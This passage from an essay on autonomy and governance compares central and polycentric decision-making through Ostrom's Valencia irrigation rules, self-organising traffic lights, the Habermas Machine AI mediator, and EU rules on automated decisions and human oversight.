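Handing over one decision can also give a person more control over the rest of her life. Buijsman and colleagues accept that this is often a good exchange. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, which is rarely a problem, and a programmer who depends on AI to write code may produce more than she could alone. They worry much more about losing control over one's values, because that loss is harder to notice and repair.

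Raz's own account of autonomy supports the exchange. He held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as the ability to choose. He imagined a man trapped for life in a pit, who can decide only when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island with a dangerous animal, who must spend every moment trying to survive. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous. A central system that removed the animal would make the woman freer, even if it consulted nobody. The example of the pit is also a good reply to Tocqueville's emphasis on small matters, because the man controls only small matters and is still not autonomous.

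The weak may have the most to gain from central decisions. Tocqueville admitted that aristocratic societies, where local powers kept the centre in check, often sacrificed the many to the few. The Dutch girl whose grant was smaller because she could sew would have had more choices under a uniform rule. Danaher's later chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that government by algorithm can both emancipate and enslave.

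Pettit's theory helps distinguish these effects. If a husband controls all of a household's money, his wife gains a good deal when the state automatically pays a benefit into her own account, because she no longer has to keep him in a good mood to buy a train ticket. But she now depends on the agency that pays her, and she is more secure only if she can challenge its decisions more effectively than she could challenge his.

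## How groups coordinate without a single controller

A person who depends on one agency is safer if another body can overrule it. Under *polycentric governance*, several independent decision-making bodies have overlapping authority and check one another, so none makes the final decision on everything. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how farmers, fishers and herders manage shared resources in this way.

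### Water in Valencia

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes the irrigated plain around Valencia in Spain, where farmers on several canals share one river. In 1435, 84 of them met to approve written rules for two of the canals. Farmers take water in turn. Each may take as much as his crops need without wasting any, but if he isn't ready when his turn comes, he waits for the next round. The next farmer in line is usually close by and impatient, so catching cheats takes almost no effort.

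The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic, who can fine offenders. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers, and the syndic of the canal concerned takes no part in the verdict.

Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements like this one with others that had failed, and drew out eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource. In Valencia, the right to water comes with land on the canal.
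2. The rules fit local conditions. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor the users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Disputes are quick and cheap to settle.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
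8. Large systems have several layers, such as a canal's own officials and a court for the whole river.

Each canal in Valencia has a central enforcer, the syndic, but the farmers elect him and the syndics of other canals can overrule him.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements in 2010 and found good support for the principles. Most were case studies, which can't show that following the principles caused the success. In Nepal, Ostrom and her colleagues compared well over a hundred irrigation systems. Systems run by farmers generally got more water to the far end of the canal than those run by a government agency, although the agency often had better dams. But the systems weren't assigned at random, and the agency may have taken on harder sites.

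### When local rule fails

Local rule tends to break down when users can't keep newcomers out. Another of Ostrom's cases is Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, where small fishing boats came to compete with trawlers, sport fishers and charter boats, and no organisation could set a rule for all of them. Local users may also manage a resource well for themselves but harm people downstream, who have no vote.

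Powerful residents can also take over local decision-making. In *Localizing Development* (2013), Mansuri and Rao of the World Bank reviewed almost 500 studies of projects that gave communities more control. The benefits tended to go to people who were more literate, less isolated and better connected to politicians. Residents may find it easier to appeal to a district official than to a landlord who chairs the village meeting.

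*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared a central formula with local judgement in 640 Indonesian communities. In some, the government used a formula based on things like the material of a home's walls to choose which households would get a cash payment. In others, residents ranked one another at a meeting. The formula was slightly better at finding households that spent little, but residents were happier with their own rankings, partly because they had a different idea of what made someone poor. At half the meetings, the researchers invited only local leaders, and the results were no worse. However, the payment was small, so leaders had little reason to cheat.

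### Traffic lights without a timetable

Coordination can also happen with very little discussion. City traffic lights usually follow a timetable that engineers work out in advance for typical conditions, such as an average morning rush. The engineers stagger neighbouring lights so that a group of cars meets one green light after another, which is known as a *green wave*. But real traffic never quite matches the average, and a green wave in one direction tends to hold up traffic in the others.

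Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, proposed letting each junction set its own lights. They took the idea from crowds at a narrow doorway, where people stream through in one direction until pressure builds on the other side and the flow reverses.

At each junction, sensors detect the cars waiting and those approaching from neighbouring junctions. For each street, software divides the number of cars a green light would let through by the time this would take, including a few seconds for changing the lights. The street with the highest result gets the green light. The rule also accounts for the delay caused by interrupting a street that already has a green light.

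Suppose one street has just cleared, and two others, A and B, are waiting. Changing the lights takes five seconds, and one car can then leave every two seconds. Three cars on street A would need 11 seconds, or 0.27 cars a second. Two cars on street B would need nine seconds, or 0.22 cars a second, so A would get the green light first. But if eight more cars are approaching B and will arrive just as its queue clears, a green light there would serve ten cars in 25 seconds, or 0.40 a second, so B would go first. The eight cars would then drive through without stopping, so a green wave can form without anyone planning it.

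This rule fails in heavy traffic when used alone. In a simulated junction between a wide main road and narrow side streets, it worked better than a fixed timetable in light traffic. Once traffic passed about 60% of capacity, the main road nearly always scored higher, and the queues on the side streets kept growing. Lämmer and Helbing also show that two junctions can jam each other under a simpler rule that works well at either one alone.

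They therefore added a second rule. A street gets priority when its queue passes a limit, and the limit falls the longer the street waits. At every level of traffic, the second rule alone did worse than the timetable, but the two rules together did better.

### What the lights save

Lämmer and Helbing then simulated a grid of 81 junctions and again found shorter queues. But they compared their method with a timetable that had random timing between junctions, and so no green waves. A simulation of central Dresden was a harder test, because engineers and the city had already tried to improve the timings there, according to TU Dresden (2009). Science News reports that across 13 junctions with traffic lights, the new method cut waiting by 56% for trams and buses, 36% for pedestrians and 9% for cars and lorries.

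The 2008 rules gave only one stream of traffic a green light at a time, which made them unsuitable for real junctions. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel removed this restriction in *Adaptive traffic signal control for real-world scenarios in agent-based transport simulations* (2019) and simulated 33,000 commuters in and around the German city of Cottbus. They also tested ordinary *actuated* signals, which keep the timetable's order but hold a green light longer if cars are coming.

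| Traffic lights in Cottbus | Average trip (minutes:seconds) | Total delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 13:24 | 1,042 |
| Actuated | 13:06 | 707 |
| Self-controlled | 13:04 | 670 |

Self-controlled traffic lights cut delay by more than a third compared with the timetable, but actuated signals achieved most of that reduction. The average commuter saved only 20 seconds a trip, partly because many trips never went through the city centre. In very heavy traffic, the self-controlled lights behaved much like a timetable.

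These comparisons are weak evidence about the best central systems, which also respond to traffic. Thunig and colleagues note that SCOOT, which adjusts a whole network's lights from a central computer, cut delay by about 12% when cities first used it. Engineers who compared network-wide control with local rules in Hamburg and Bremerhaven found that neither was clearly better.

Field evidence for self-control is limited. Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues, two of whom founded the company that supplies self-control, report in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* (2021) that it clearly improved traffic at two junctions in Lucerne, where it replaced a well-configured actuated system. Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas evaluated the same trial for the university ETH Zurich in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung* (2020), comparing waiting times under the old and new systems. Two junctions are too few to test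 coordination across a city.

### From junctions to societies

Dirk Helbing, a physicist and sociologist who helped design the lights, thinks they hold a lesson for government. In *Google as God* (2013), he argues that no supercomputer can find the best settings for a large city's traffic lights in real time, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the city. He concludes that a computer could never optimise a whole society, however benevolent its owner. He wants institutions that let people adapt to local needs and coordinate with one another.

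Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, adds an argument that doesn't depend on computing power. Somebody has to choose what a central system should aim for, and a bad choice may take years to show. Everyone suffers from the mistake if they all follow the same aim, but if groups pursue different aims, some will probably do better and the others can copy them. He therefore wants people to choose and adapt the software that filters their information, and opposition parties to have access to any very capable AI the government uses.

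The second argument is stronger than the first, because a central planner, like a junction, doesn't need the perfect answer. Lämmer and Helbing settle for a good solution that software can find quickly, and a central computer can do the same. Helbing also claims that rule by a benevolent dictator has always failed and cannot manage complex societies for long. In 2015 he expected China to become more democratic in the coming years, but it has not.

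Traffic is also unusually well suited to control without a central controller. Cars that leave one junction soon arrive at the next, so each junction can get most of the information it needs from its neighbours. A decision about carbon emissions, by contrast, affects people who will never be neighbours. Traffic engineers can measure delay within minutes and mostly agree that less is better, whereas citizens disagree about what a school or a tax should achieve. The 2008 model assumes that drivers keep to their routes and that queues never block the junction behind. Real drivers would change routes if a street got faster, which can cancel out the improvement (Braess's paradox).

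Traffic lights have no interests. Every junction runs software from the same designers, and in Lucerne the operator decides how much weight to give a pedestrian's wait relative to a bus's. Each junction does its own calculations, but one authority keeps the right to decide. Self-controlled lights are therefore good evidence that a city can distribute its calculations, but much weaker evidence that it should distribute the power to make decisions.

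Helbing accepts that some problems can be solved well from the top down, and that self-organising systems fail if they have the wrong rules, as he thinks the financial system did. Somebody still has to set those rules, but a central authority can do so without making every decision. For example, it can set a road toll and leave each driver free to choose a route.

### A machine that looks for common ground

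Farmers on a canal can meet in person, but a country can't. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an AI mediator that could help larger numbers of people agree. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works with small groups in five steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a political question.
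2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to pick the best.
4. The members read the chosen statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The models use the criticisms to produce a revised statement, which the members then judge.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

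A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and professional mediators might have done better than the ordinary participants who filled that role. Agreement also doesn't show that a statement is right. The machine did not check facts, and a group that converges on one statement loses some of the independence that makes a majority's judgement reliable.

Later projects have used similar tools outside the laboratory. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI from Jigsaw, a Google unit, sorted and summarised the results. More than half the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. But the participants were volunteers, and people agree more easily on which ideas they like than on which to fund.

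Konya and colleagues (2025) worked with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. The group used language models and repeated rounds of voting to produce joint demands to world leaders, each with at least 84% support on both sides. This is impressive in wartime, though peacebuilders are easier to bring to agreement than their governments.

### Is the mediator a new centre?

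In all these projects, people kept the right to accept or reject the result, but the Habermas Machine still has some of an agenda-setter's power. Participants never see most of the drafts, because the software has already eliminated them using a model's predictions of how participants would vote. If two statements would both win majority support, the software selects which one the group considers. A slight slant would be hard to notice in a single group. If thousands of councils used the same company's model, they would all have the same slant, and the company could change it with an update.

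Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears this kind of influence. Governments already use *nudges*, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. Koralus argues that AI could nudge people everywhere at once and weaken how they learn from one another's different judgements. He would rather AI asked people questions that help them think for themselves. He also points out that reliable framing effects are hard to find and that some weaken with experience, so a mediator may have less influence over people who know the subject well.

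The more a group can do without the mediator, the less the mediator becomes a central controller. A council could run two companies' models on the same opinions and compare the statements, publish the rejected drafts, or let any member put a rival text to the vote. These measures would let members overrule the software, much as farmers can take a dispute with their own syndic to the other syndics. They take little effort, but a council used to having software write its agreements might stop using them.

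### The right to a human

When people can't avoid a central system, the law may limit what that system can decide alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

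Courts have resisted letting organisations use the word "solely" to avoid the right by having a clerk approve each result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because staff involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make it clearer that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it.

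For high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its results and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it. According to The National Law Review in July 2026, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, and the first of them now apply from December 2027.

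Most Americans say they want a right to deal with a human, and it matters most to people who can't go elsewhere, such as benefit claimants. But their lack of choice also weakens the right, because the agency loses nothing by handling complaints badly. Article 22 also lets the organisation that made the decision provide the human reviewer. English school admission appeals, by contrast, go to an independent panel.

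The right to ask for a review also helps only those who use it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, one claimant in ten asks for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the cases they see. Only 60 of the 1,000 get their money. The rest are likely to include people who are ill, short of time or unaware that anything went wrong. A court ruling against the rule itself could help all 1,000, as the test case against Robodebt did in Australia.

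Oversight under the AI Act doesn't depend on a complaint, so it could protect people who can't practically appeal. But reviewers tend to follow an answer they have already seen, so an overseer could do more by deciding a random sample of cases without first seeing the system's answers. If 50 of 500 sampled refusals were wrong, the agency would have good reason to suspend the system and reopen the other cases, including those of people who never complained.
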